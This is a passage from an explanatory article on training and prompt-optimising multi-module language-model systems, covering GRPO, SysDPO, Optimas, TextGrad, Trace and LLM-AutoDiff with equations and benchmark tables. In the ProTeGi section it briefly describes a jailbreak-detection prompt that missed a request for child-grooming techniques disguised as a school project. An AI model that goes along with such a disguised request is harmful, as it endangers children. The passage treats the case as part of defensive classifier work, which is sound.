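*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) made this automatic for systems with many random steps. A stochastic computation graph has deterministic nodes, as in ordinary autodiff, and stochastic nodes, whose values the program samples. The software builds a surrogate function whose ordinary gradient equals the estimate, then applies standard backpropagation to it. For the two-hop system, with its three model calls, the surrogate is

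$$S(\theta) = R \sum_{k=1}^{3} \log p_{\theta}(y_k \mid x_k)$$

where $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the text that call $k$ received and produced, and $R$ counts as a constant. The searches don't appear, because they have no parameters to train. As *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) explains, gradient descent with this estimator "reinforces" the samples that happened to turn out well.

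So a numerical gradient can reach every module whose weights are open, across any number of searches, branches and interpreters. But all three calls receive the same $R$. If the summary was excellent but the final module copied the date wrongly, the summary gets the same reward as a useless one that also ended in failure. The difference in their quality affects the gradient only on average, over many rollouts.

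### Why a single score is expensive

In the example, each rollout contributes 0.5, −0.5 or 0 to the estimate, with a standard deviation of about 0.37, or 15 times the derivative of 0.025. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score of 0.55, from every $R$ leaves the average estimate unchanged and cuts the standard deviation to about 0.25. Even with the baseline, it takes 392 rollouts for the derivative to be two standard errors away from zero.

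A plain comparison of the two queries leads to the same number. With $n$ rollouts of each, the standard error of the difference in success rates is $\sqrt{(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5)/n}$. For the true difference of 0.1 to equal two standard errors,

$$n = \frac{0.24 + 0.25}{(0.1/2)^2} = 196$$

This comparison takes 196 rollouts of each query, or 1,176 model calls in total for the two-hop system. Even then, the observed difference will be less than two standard errors about half the time. Telling 51% from 50% takes about 20,000 rollouts of each option.

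Training needs somewhat fewer rollouts than this suggests. The same rollouts provide information about every weight, and each gradient descent step doesn't have to be accurate, since errors partly cancel over thousands of updates. But a backward pass through the small network in the second section gave exact derivatives from one run.

### Learning from finished runs

The simplest use of the score is as a filter. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, ran a system on its training questions, kept the execution traces that ended in a correct answer, and fine-tuned (further trained) the language model to reproduce each module's outputs in those traces. Their method, BetterTogether, alternates this with prompt optimisation. It first searches for good worked examples to put in the prompts, then fine-tunes on runs made with those prompts, then searches again.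 Users can change the order in DSPy, a Python library for building and optimising such systems.

They tested it on three small open models and three tasks, of which only HotpotQA used several modules. There the system had two modules that wrote search queries and one that wrote the answer, and the scores were the percentage of exactly correct answers:

| Strategy | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
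|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 17.2 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Weights only | 22.9 | 12.2 | 34.8 |
| Prompts only | 33.8 | 33.3 | 46.9 |
| Prompts, weights, prompts | 37.6 | 34.8 | 46.7 |

Some combination of prompt and weight optimisation performed best in seven of the nine pairings of model and task, but on HotpotQA nearly all of the improvement came from the prompts. Fine-tuning alone was unreliable. On a flower-classification task, the original Llama 2 system got nothing right, so there were no successful runs to learn from. On school mathematics, a second round of fine-tuning cut Llama 3's accuracy from 75.1% to 44.1%. The method does need few rollouts. One round of fine-tuning takes a single pass over 1,000 HotpotQA questions, or about 3,000 model calls.

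Filtering throws away the failures. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, learn from pairs of runs, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a single model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. SysDPO, their extension, applies it to everything the system produced in a run, including the intermediate text. If $s$ is all of that output, its probability is a product with one factor for each model call:

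$$p_\theta(s \mid x) = \prod_k p_{\theta_k}(y_k \mid x_k)$$

The loss for a preferred run $s^w$ and a rejected run $s^l$ is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(s^w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(s^w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(s^l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(s^l \mid x)} \right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from the system before training, $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the system may move from its starting point. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, each model gets its own term and its own gradient, and nothing has to flow through the text between them.

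In the main experiment, a language model wrote three captions for a request such as three scenes, each colder than the one before, and an image generator drew them. Training both models on 6,000 comparisons increased how often the images were in the right order from 32% to 73%. Training only the language model gave 65%, and training only the image generator gave 38%. Drawing four sequences from the untrained system and keeping the best gave 67%. The same kind of automatic image scorer chose the preferred sequences for training and scored the test, so the system may partly have learned the scorer's quirks.

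Wang and colleagues also trained two small language models together, one drafting an answer and the other revising it. Training took about 30 hours on one H200, a high-end Nvidia GPU. A GPT-4 judge preferred the pair's answers to the reference answers 19.8% of the time, up from 12.8%. Training each model separately gave 16.6%. With only 193 test instructions, the gap between joint and separate training is about six instructions, which is weak evidence for joint training.

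### Comparing rollouts in groups

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has become a standard way to train language models with scores. The model answers the same prompt $G$ times. The method scores each answer and computes its advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

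The group's mean serves as the baseline, so there is no need for a second network to predict the score. If 3 of 12 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 12 are right or all 12 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO then maximises the following quantity, averaged first over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers:

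$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\; \rho_{\text{clip}}\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, and $\rho_{\text{clip}}$ is the same ratio limited to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. The limit stops a token from adding more to the objective once its probability has moved that far. $D_{\text{KL}}$ penalises divergence from the original model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty.

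A compound system makes several calls per rollout, and the prompts for later calls differ between rollouts because earlier outputs differ. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) groups calls by position. For example, the second calls to the query writer across all rollouts on the same question form one group. Each call receives its rollout's final score. If a rollout never reached that call, the method can fill the gap by repeating another member of the group.

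They compared this multi-module GRPO with MIPROv2, a prompt optimiser from Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, on three tasks and two open models with about 8 billion parameters each. In HoVer, the task closest to the running example, the system searches in four rounds for the Wikipedia articles relevant to a claim. The HoVer columns show the percentage of the needed passages that the system found.

| Strategy | HoVer, Llama 3.1 | HoVer, Qwen3 | Average of all tasks and models |
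|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.5 | 60.6 | 66.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 63.4 | 69.3 | 70.0 |
| Multi-module GRPO | 60.2 | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| MIPROv2, then GRPO | 68.3 | 71.5 | 73.4 |

GRPO barely helped Llama on HoVer until MIPROv2 had improved the prompts. Ziems and colleagues suggest that a weak system rarely produces a good rollout, so GRPO has little to reinforce. When training did work, the system's behaviour changed in sensible ways. For one claim about a television series, the untuned system searched with a full sentence and found none of the three relevant articles. After GRPO, it searched with the names of the actors, the character and the series, and found all three.

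GRPO trained for 750 steps, with 4 questions per step and 12 rollouts per question, or 36,000 rollouts in total. This took an average of 18.7 hours on two H100 GPUs, while MIPROv2 took 1.4 hours on one. GRPO used about 27 times as much GPU time to gain an extra 1.2 points on average. Agrawal and colleagues chose GRPO as the main comparison for GEPA, their own prompt optimiser. GRPO can probably be improved further, since a variant that treats each rollout as a single unit, with a different loss and more tuning, reached 75.3 on HoVer with Qwen3.

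Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, found that GRPO can become unstable when the modules run at different rates. Suppose one of ten rollouts succeeds, so the mean score is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.3. The answer writer ran in only two of them, the successful one and one failure, because the others used up their turns on searching. With the overall mean and standard deviation, its advantages are 3 and −0.33. The average of their squares is 4.6, so its updates can be much larger than intended. Dr. MAS computes the mean and standard deviation for each module from the steps in which it was active, which gives advantages of 1 and −1. (The groups in multi-module GRPO have a similar effect, since each has its own average.)

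In relative terms, Dr. MAS scored 5.6% higher than ordinary GRPO in mathematics (about 3.2 points) and 15.2% higher in question answering with search (about 5.3 points). Most of the gain in search comes from one setting with separate 7-billion-parameter models, where training with ordinary GRPO led the system to stop searching altogether. It scored 28.0 in that setting, against 43.8 with Dr. MAS. Preventing such a collapse is valuable, but the average gain in the other three search settings was only about 1.8 points. Separate models also need more memory, so the software loads each one onto a shared pool of GPUs only when it is needed.

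### Giving each module its own score

All the methods so far give every module the same final score. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, instead train a language model to score each module's output according to how much it is likely to help the whole system. To collect training data for the first summary in the two-hop system, for example, Optimas would sample two summaries of the same search results, run the rest of the system several times from each, and mark the one with the higher average score as better. The reward model then learns from such pairs:

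$$L_k = -\log \sigma\big( r_k(x_k, y_k^+) - r_k(x_k, y_k^-) \big)$$

where $r_k$ is the local reward for module $k$, and $y_k^+$ and $y_k^-$ are the better and worse outputs.

With a local reward, each module can use whatever optimiser suits it, such as reinforcement learning for weights, a search over candidate wordings for prompts, or sampling for settings like the number of documents to retrieve. None of this requires running the whole system. Optimas then tests the change on a small validation set and keeps it only if the system's real score rises. It also updates the reward models, because a summary that suited the old query writer may not suit the new one. In theory, under certain assumptions, the process converges to a point where no change to a single module would help, though changing two modules together might.

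Optimas improved all five systems tested. On HotpotQA, the system's score, which measures how much its answers overlap with the correct ones, rose from 33.8 to 50.5, compared with 44.9 for DSPy's prompt optimisation. Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but in two of the five cases they did not use the highest competing score. Using the highest score in every case gives an average gain of about 10.6%, or 4.1 points. Optimas needed the equivalent of about 710 full runs per system, slightly fewer than DSPy. That excludes the GPU time for training the reward model.

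The reward model ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78% of the time on average. GPT-4o, given 20 examples to learn from, did so 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. On HotpotQA, the local reward had learned to rate short answers higher because extra words lower the overlap score. This helps on the benchmark, but users might not always want short answers.

Local rewards still depend on running the rest of the system to find out which output was better, and chance also affects those runs. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces this noise by using the same random numbers downstream for both options. In the best case for the earlier example, the specific query would succeed in every run where the vague one did, and in another 10% of runs. The difference would then reach two standard errors after 36 pairs instead of 196. The method requires tools to be deterministic or their results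 to be stored, so it can't use a live web search unless the system saves the results.

Another approach uses the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a module's contribution over every possible combination of the other modules. Three modules have 8 possible combinations, and twenty have about a million. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the method as intractable for the large teams of agents used in industry, even with sampling.

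### Does it help to train the modules together?

Most of these studies compare a jointly trained system with an untrained one, or with the same system trained another way. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) included a more demanding comparison. They trained one model to answer questions by itself, then put a copy of it in every role of a system that had never been trained as a whole. They tested 36 settings, covering three system designs, mathematics and coding tasks, models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and shared or separate weights.

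Joint training with GRPO improved every system over its untrained version. But in two of the three designs, copies of the individually trained model did as well or better. One was voting, in which three models answer and a fourth combines the results. With 1.7-billion-parameter models in mathematics, joint training with separate weights raised voting accuracy from 31.2% to 50.9%, while copies of the individually trained model reached 50.2%. Part of the reason may be the shared score, which rewards a wrong answer whenever the other voters outvote it. Scoring each voter on its own answer narrowed the gap in skill between these voters and the individually trained model, but did not close it.

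The exception was a design in which a generator writes an answer and an evaluator can send it back. When the two had separate weights, joint training beat the individually trained copies in mathematics at every size, and in coding at the two smaller sizes. The evaluator learned to return answers that had hit the length limit, and the generator learned to finish them on the next attempt. Neither skill is much use without the other, so it makes sense that joint training helped. However, much of the advantage over a single response came from having more room to write. Letting the individually trained model write longer answers closed most of that gap at the larger sizes.

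Zeng and colleagues trained each setting only once, and their models were small, so the exact margins are uncertain. They report that the developers of Kimi K2.5, a large system, froze the sub-agents and trained only the model that directs them, because it was unclear which model to credit for a result and training them all together was unstable.

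## How do TextGrad and Trace pass feedback backwards in words?

If the two-hop system gives the wrong date of birth, numerical training has only a score of 0 to learn from. A programmer who read the execution trace might see that the first summary left out the singer's name, and would rewrite the summary prompt. TextGrad and Trace, both from June 2024, use a language model to read what happened and write down what should change. This could take far less compute than estimating a derivative from hundreds of rollouts, if the model's diagnosis is right.

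### Criticism of a single prompt

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, had already used a language model's criticism as the "gradient" for one prompt. They designed their method, ProTeGi, for tasks such as recognising hate speech. Each step works like this:

1. Run the current prompt on 64 training examples and collect the mistakes.
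2. Show a language model the prompt and four of the mistakes, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
3. For each reason, ask the model to rewrite the prompt so as to fix the problem.
4. Ask for two paraphrases of each new prompt.
5. Test a selection of the candidates on training examples and keep the best four for the next step.

One group of four mistakes therefore produces 12 candidates, and their quality varies. One starting prompt was for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round an AI system's protections. With this prompt, the model missed a message that asked for common child-grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, but the rewritten prompt was for detecting messages about grooming, which is a different task. In another case, the new prompt gave a sensible definition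 of hate speech, but Pryzant and colleagues thought the model had drawn on its own knowledge instead of the criticism.

ProTeGi therefore relies heavily on testing. To save model calls, it treats the choice between candidates as a bandit problem, named after a gambler looking for the best of several slot machines. One version repeatedly tests whichever prompt $p$ has the highest value of

$$Q(p) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

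where $Q(p)$ is the prompt's average score so far, $N(p)$ is the number of examples it has had, $t$ is the number of the current round, and $c$ is a constant, set to 2. In round 10, a prompt that has scored 0.8 on 20 examples gets a value of about 1.48, and one that has scored 0.7 on only 5 examples gets 2.06. ProTeGi tests the second prompt next because its true quality is less certain. With a budget of 50 examples per candidate, this selection rule reached a score of 0.85 on jailbreak detection, compared with 0.77 when every candidate got the same number of tests.

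Across four classification tasks, ProTeGi improved on the original prompts by an average of 15.3%. It beat a search that only paraphrased the prompts, without criticism, by 3.9%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from trying many wordings and keeping the best, with the criticism adding a smaller amount. In a comparison with 12 runs per task, ProTeGi's lead over paraphrasing ranged from 1 to 5 points. Scores peaked after about three steps on all four tasks, which Pryzant and colleagues suspected was due to overfitting or a local optimum.

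### From one prompt to a graph

ProTeGi improves one prompt for one model call. TextGrad, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, extends the idea to computation graphs, so that criticism of a final answer can lead to criticism of a prompt several steps earlier.

The nodes of TextGrad's graph are variables, most of them pieces of text, such as a prompt, a summary or an answer. Each has a value, a short description of its role and a flag for whether the optimiser may change it. In the forward pass, TextGrad runs the modules and records which variables were used to produce each new one. The last variable is the loss, which can be a paragraph instead of a number. For example, a language model might write the loss by comparing the system's answer with the correct one and explaining what is wrong.

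The backward pass then collects criticism for each variable $v$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \bigcup_{w \,\in\, \text{successors of } v} \nabla_f\!\left(v,\; w,\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right)$$

The successors of $v$ are the variables that the system computed directly from it, $f$ is the operation that produced the successor $w$, and $\partial L / \partial w$ is the criticism that $w$ has already received. The rule has the same form as the backpropagation rule, except that the union sign means collecting the contributions in a list instead of adding them, and the gradient operator $\nabla_f$ replaces multiplication by a slope. When $f$ is a model call, the operator is a request to a language model to suggest how to improve the call's input, given that input, the call's output and the criticism of the output.

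In an invented example, the two-hop system is asked when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, and it answers "1985", the year the band formed. The table shows the steps backwards from that answer.

| Variable | Value in this run | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "1985" | This is the year the band formed. The question asks for the singer's date of birth. |
| Second set of documents | Articles about the band's early years | None of them gives the singer's date of birth. |
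| Second query | "Radiohead origin date" | It should name the singer and ask for a date of birth. |
| First summary | "Radiohead are a rock band formed in Abingdon in 1985." | (1) The singer's name is missing, so the query writer could not search for it. (2) The only date is the wrong kind of date. |
| Summary prompt | "Given the question and the passages, write a summary." | Ask for the names of any people the question refers to indirectly. |

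The summary receives two criticisms because both the query writer and the answer writer used it. The other two prompts also get criticisms. Finally, the optimiser model receives each prompt with its criticisms and writes a new version. It might add this sentence to the summary prompt: "Always keep the name of a person whom the question describes but does not name."

The example assumes that a developer has written a gradient operator for the search engine, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues left retrieval to future work. It also assumes that the model makes a good diagnosis. The model could instead have told the answer writer to check whether a date is a date of birth, which is reasonable advice but would not help the system find Thom Yorke's birthday. Researchers disagree about how much such criticism has in common with a gradient, and *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic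 Prompt Optimization* (2025) calls the metaphor flawed.

One backward pass through a graph with $n$ connections takes at most $n$ model calls. The two-hop system needs eight. The first generates a criticism of the answer. Three more pass that criticism to the answer prompt, the first summary and the second set of documents, and one passes it from those documents to the second query. Two pass it from the query to its prompt and to the summary, and the last passes it from the summary to the summary prompt. This is twice as many calls as the forward pass, which takes four including the evaluation. As in reverse-mode autodiff, the number of calls grows with the size of the computation, not with the number of prompts multiplied by the number of runs.

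But each of those calls is slow. Yin and Wang (2025) extend TextGrad in *LLM-AutoDiff* and report that the backward pass for a batch of four examples takes up to 70 seconds, even in a system with a single model call. Writing a new prompt takes about another 10 seconds.

### The same loop as PyTorch

TextGrad's programming interface copies PyTorch's almost line for line. This is a PyTorch training loop for the small network from the earlier sections:

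```python
optimizer = torch.optim.SGD([w, b, v], lr=0.01)
for x, y in data:
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss = (v * torch.relu(w * x + b) - y) ** 2
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

A TextGrad loop for one prompt looks like this:

```python
prompt = tg.Variable("Answer the question.", requires_grad=True,
    role_description="instructions for the answer writer")
model = tg.BlackboxLLM(system_prompt=prompt)
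optimizer = tg.TextualGradientDescent(parameters=[prompt])
for x, y in data:
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss = loss_fn(model(x), y)
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

In both cases, `zero_grad` clears the old feedback, `backward` produces new feedback and `step` changes the parameters. TextGrad has no learning rate in this loop, because the optimiser model decides how much of the prompt to rewrite. TextGrad joins the criticisms from a batch of examples. It can also show the optimiser model earlier versions of the prompt, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare to momentum. The user can add constraints in plain English, such as a required format for the last line of the answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that models follow a few simple constraints well but become less reliable when there are many.

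Although TextGrad resembles PyTorch, in the prompt experiments it tested each new prompt on a validation set and kept it only if the score rose. Ordinary gradient descent applies every update without checking whether it helped. TextGrad needs the check because a rewritten prompt can easily be worse than the old one, but testing on 100 validation questions takes many more model calls than writing the criticisms for a batch of three.

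### Improving one answer or a reusable prompt

TextGrad can optimise either an answer or a prompt. In instance optimisation, the variable is an answer, such as a program or a molecule, to a single problem. The model criticises and revises it several times, and nothing carries over to the next problem. In prompt optimisation, the variable is a prompt that has to work on questions that weren't used to optimise it.

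Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported these results in 2024, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2025. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Task | Starting point | Comparison method | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One answer at a time (GPT-4o)* | | | |
| LeetCode Hard (programming) | 23 | 31 (Reflexion) | 36 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 51.0 | – | 55.0 |
| *A reusable prompt (GPT-3.5)* | | | |
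| Object counting | 77.8 | 84.9 (DSPy) | 91.9 |
| Word sorting | 76.7 | 79.8 (DSPy) | 79.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.9 | 81.1 (DSPy) | 81.1 |

On the programming problems, TextGrad ran a few local tests, had GPT-4o explain the failures, and revised the program up to five times. Reflexion, an earlier method, also has a model reflect on failed tests and try again. TextGrad scored five points higher, which is respectable given that Reflexion had one worked example to learn from and TextGrad had none. But the two methods are similar, because when the only variable is a single program, TextGrad's backward pass is much the same as asking for a review and then a revision.

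The GPQA result is weaker evidence. TextGrad revised each solution three times and took a majority vote over all the versions, whereas the baseline was a single answer. Voting often raises accuracy even when the answers aren't criticised. The gain over GPT-4o's official score at the time, 53.6%, was 1.4 points, or about three of the 198 questions in the benchmark's hardest subset.

Models have since passed these scores without such help. GPT-6 Astra answers 96.3% of the 198 questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45%. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from its main index in September 2026 because leading models had saturated it, so a method for refining answers now has little room to show an improvement on it.

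To optimise the reusable prompts, GPT-3.5 did the tasks and the stronger GPT-4o wrote the criticisms. The developer pays for the stronger model only during optimisation and can then run the cheaper one with the better prompt. TextGrad used only 36 training examples, in 12 batches of three. On object counting, the final prompt told the model to list each item with its quantity, add up the list and check the total. DSPy, which added worked examples to the prompt instead, did equally well on two of the three tasks. Combining its examples with TextGrad's instructions raised the mathematics score slightly, to 82.1%.

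Other teams got somewhat less than the reported 91.9% for object counting. The developers of Trace ran TextGrad's released code with slightly different versions of the models and got 89.2%. Yin and Wang divided the questions differently and got 95.25% on the validation questions but 84.5% on the test questions. This large gap suggests that choosing the prompt with the best validation score had overfitted the 100 validation questions. Both teams were promoting their own alternatives, but even 84.5% would be a real improvement on 77.8%.

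None of these tasks used more than one language-model module. The results show that a model can improve a text by criticising it, as ProTeGi and Reflexion had already shown, but not whether criticism stays accurate when it passes from an answer to a query, and from the query to a summary.

### Molecules and radiotherapy plans

Two scientific applications of TextGrad put other software into the graph. In the first, the variable was a molecule, written as a string of letters and symbols. One program estimated how strongly the molecule would bind to a target protein, another scored how much it resembled a usable drug, and GPT-4o turned the scores into advice on changing the structure. The two scores conflict because larger molecules tend to bind better but are harder for the body to absorb. For each of 58 proteins, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran ten rounds from each of three starting fragments,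 and both scores improved for every protein. For the 29 proteins with approved drugs, the new molecules had similar binding scores to the drugs and higher drug-likeness scores. The comparison favours TextGrad because it was optimising these two scores, whereas an approved drug also has to be safe, effective and possible to manufacture.

The second application was radiotherapy for prostate cancer. A numerical program calculates the beams from a set of weights, which specify how important it is to hit the tumour and to spare the bladder, the rectum and other tissue. Human planners adjust the weights by trial and error. TextGrad adjusted them in response to GPT-4o's comments on each plan. When radiation spilled outside the target area, TextGrad raised the target's weight, and when that left the bladder and rectum less protected, it raised theirs slightly. To show the model how the weights affect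 the plan, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave it earlier weights and the plans they had produced. For five patients, the resulting plans delivered a higher average dose to the target, and lower average doses to the bladder and rectum, than the plans doctors had used.

All of this work was simulated. Nobody made the molecules or treated a patient with the plans, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the ultimate test requires laboratory and clinical work. Still, the radiotherapy study shows feedback passing back through a program that has no calculus-based gradient operator, in a case with five weights to set and a clear clinical goal.

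### Trace: one call for the whole graph

Ching-An Cheng, Allen Nie and Adith Swaminathan developed Trace at about the same time and had submitted it to a conference before TextGrad came out. In *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*, they start from a general definition of the problem, which they call optimisation with trace oracle, or OPTO. An OPTO problem consists of a set $\Theta$ of allowed parameters, a context $\omega$ and a trace oracle $\mathcal{T}$. In each round, the optimiser picks parameters $\theta$ from $\Theta$ and receives

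$$(f, g) = \mathcal{T}(\theta)$$

where $g$ is the graph of everything the program computed in that run, and $f$ is feedback on the output. The context $\omega$ stays the same throughout and explains what to do with the feedback. It can be as short as "Follow the feedback". The parameters can be prompts, numbers or the code of a function, and the feedback can be a score, a sentence or an error message. The graph may have a different shape in each round, for example when the two-hop system skips its second search.

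Training a neural network is a special case in which $\theta$ is the weights, $f$ is the loss and $\omega$ is an instruction to minimise it. The optimiser can work out the gradient from $g$. With only $f$, it would have a single number and no indication of which way to change the weights.

Trace is a Python library that supplies $g$. The developer marks the values and functions that the optimiser may change, and Trace records the graph as the program runs. It then extracts the minimal subgraph, which contains everything on a path from a parameter to the output, plus the direct inputs to those steps. For the two-hop system, the subgraph includes the documents from the first search but not the search itself, since no prompt can affect that search.

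TextGrad passes each variable a newly written criticism, whereas Trace passes the recorded steps themselves. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a much shorter message would not be enough. Backpropagation can use a short message because a derivative summarises the effect that a tiny change would have on everything downstream. For arbitrary programs and feedback, there may be no such summary, and the amount of information to pass back can grow with the number of steps.

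An optimiser called OptoPrime writes the subgraph out as a report that looks like a program under repair. For the failed run about Radiohead, it might read as follows:

```
#Code:
summary = summarise(summary_prompt, question, docs1)
query = write_query(query_prompt, question, summary)
docs2 = search(query)
answer = write_answer(answer_prompt, question, summary, docs2)
#Values:
summary = "Radiohead are a rock band formed in Abingdon in 1985."
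query = "Radiohead origin date"
#Output:
answer = "1985"
#Feedback:
Wrong. The correct answer is 7 October 1968.
```

The full report would also contain the three prompts, the documents and a description of each function. In one call, a model reads all of this, reasons about what went wrong and proposes new values for any of the prompts. OptoPrime can also include earlier parameters with the feedback they received, which helps when the feedback is only a number.

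### What the graph adds

Cheng and colleagues first tested OptoPrime on small numerical puzzles, where the right answer is easy to check. In one example, a program starts with $x = -1$, multiplies it by a negative number to get $a = 2$, adds 1 to get 3, and multiplies the two results to get 6. The feedback is that the output should be larger. A model that reads these steps can work out that it should lower $x$. On 30 such random problems, OptoPrime did about as well as the Adam optimiser, which uses exact gradients. A version that received the same feedback but no graph struggled to find the answer.

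The graph also helped with a simulated robot arm, where the parameter was the Python code controlling the arm. Each training round was one attempt of up to ten movements. Hiding the execution trace made the learned controllers clearly worse and less stable.

They then tried OptoPrime on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, with 15 training and 5 validation examples for each. They started from a DSPy program with one model call. OptoPrime could change the prompt, the function that inserts the question into it, and the function that extracts the answer from the model's reply. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the version that asked the model to reason step by step.

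| Version | 12 language tasks | 11 algorithmic tasks | All 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 73.7 | 68.0 | 70.4 |
| DSPy's prompt optimiser | 73.9 | 70.0 | 71.6 |
| Trace with OptoPrime | 75.8 | 80.6 | 78.6 |

Nearly all of OptoPrime's advantage over DSPy's optimiser is on the algorithmic tasks. DSPy's optimiser could change only the prompt, while OptoPrime could also rewrite the code that extracts the answer. Answers counted only if they were correct and in the right format, so this may explain much of the difference. The result is a good argument for optimising code and prompts together, but it doesn't show that OptoPrime is better at improving a prompt.

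Cheng and colleagues compared their optimiser directly with TextGrad by running both through TextGrad's own evaluation code. The times they reported include validation and testing, but they gave none for GSM8K.

| Task | TextGrad accuracy | OptoPrime accuracy | TextGrad minutes | OptoPrime minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 53.2 | 59.6 | 19.5 | 12.2 |
| Machine-learning questions | 86.1 | 86.6 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
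| College physics questions | 93.1 | 94.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Object counting | 89.2 | 89.4 | 142.9 | 55.9 |
| Word sorting | 72.0 | 71.6 | 211.1 | 82.5 |
| GSM8K | 82.4 | 82.5 | – | – |

OptoPrime and TextGrad have about the same accuracy except on GPQA. Cheng and colleagues describe OptoPrime as about three times as fast, but in the table it is 1.6 to 2.6 times as fast. OptoPrime is faster because it makes one model call per update, while the number of calls TextGrad makes grows with the size of the graph.

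In that single call, the model must read the whole subgraph and assign blame for the failure, so the result depends on how well it can debug a long program and how much text it can take in. Cheng and colleagues say that OptoPrime works well on graphs of moderate size, but that these two abilities limit how far it can scale. TextGrad's calls are short and each covers one connection, so a larger graph needs more calls but doesn't make any of them much harder. However, in each call the model has only the criticism passed to it as evidence of the failure. If the criticism of the second query is wrong, the model is unlikely to catch the error when it criticises the summary. The systems benchmarked in the table are too small for either problem to arise, so the results don't show which is worse.

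Trace separates recording the graph from the optimiser, so it can also use TextGrad's method. Cheng and colleagues reimplemented TextGrad inside Trace and got similar results. Trace cannot record a function that changes its data in place unless the developer first makes a copy, and the 2024 version did not support programs spread over several machines.

### Loops and searches in LLM-AutoDiff

Yin and Wang's LLM-AutoDiff keeps TextGrad's step-by-step criticism and adds features that TextGrad lacked for systems like the two-hop one. The first addition handles operations that have no prompt, such as a search. If the operation has one input, LLM-AutoDiff passes the criticism through unchanged, with no model call. For example, a complaint about the second set of documents becomes a complaint about the query that fetched them. If the operation has several inputs, as when the system merges two lists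 of documents, LLM-AutoDiff uses a language model to judge which input caused the problem.

Their second addition deals with loops. Suppose one module writes both search queries, using the same prompt each time. After a failed run, the first call might receive the criticism "search for the band" and the second "search for the singer by name". In an unordered list, these look like contradictory advice about the same prompt. LLM-AutoDiff therefore labels each criticism with the number of the call it belongs to:

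$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = \bigcup_{t=1}^{T} \left\{ \left( t,\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial v^{(t)}} \cdot \frac{\partial v^{(t)}}{\partial P} \right) \right\}$$

Here $P$ is the prompt, $T$ is the number of times the module ran, and $v^{(t)}$ is its output on call $t$. The dot means that a language model turns criticism of the output into criticism of the prompt. With the labels, the optimiser model can infer that the prompt should ask for the band first and then the singer. Recurrent neural networks don't need these labels, because backpropagation adds up the derivatives from every step and the order of a sum doesn't matter.

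LLM-AutoDiff also saves calls by criticising only the runs that went wrong. If a system already gets 40 of 50 training questions right, a random batch of four contains no mistakes about 40% of the time, and TextGrad would then rewrite the prompt with nothing to fix. A new prompt has to beat the old one on the current batch before LLM-AutoDiff tests it on the full validation set. LLM-AutoDiff also treats the instructions, the output format and the worked examples as separate variables, so a criticism of one does not lead the optimiser model to rewrite the others.

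Yin and Wang tested two-hop systems on HotpotQA, with GPT-3.5 doing the task and GPT-4o writing the criticisms. They trained on 50 questions and tested on 200. With two separate query writers, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 40.5% to 48.3%. With one query writer called twice, it rose to 49.6%. An agent that decided when to search improved from 16.5% to 32.3%. These encouraging results are among the first for written feedback passed through several modules.

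The comparisons with other optimisers are less clear. Yin and Wang's claim that LLM-AutoDiff consistently outperforms TextGrad is based only on tasks with a single model call. In the two-hop system with separate query writers, DSPy's optimiser did better when it could add worked examples, rising from a lower starting point of 36.5% to 50.6%.

Yin and Wang also replaced the written gradients with plain records of inputs, outputs and scores, which the optimiser model had to interpret itself. This lowered accuracy in the two-hop system by only 1.9 points, from 48.3% to 46.4%, or about four of the 200 questions. The loss was slightly larger, at 2.4 points, on a task that uses one model call to sort questions into six categories, although Yin and Wang conclude that written gradients matter most in complex systems.

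## Do textual gradients behave like gradients?

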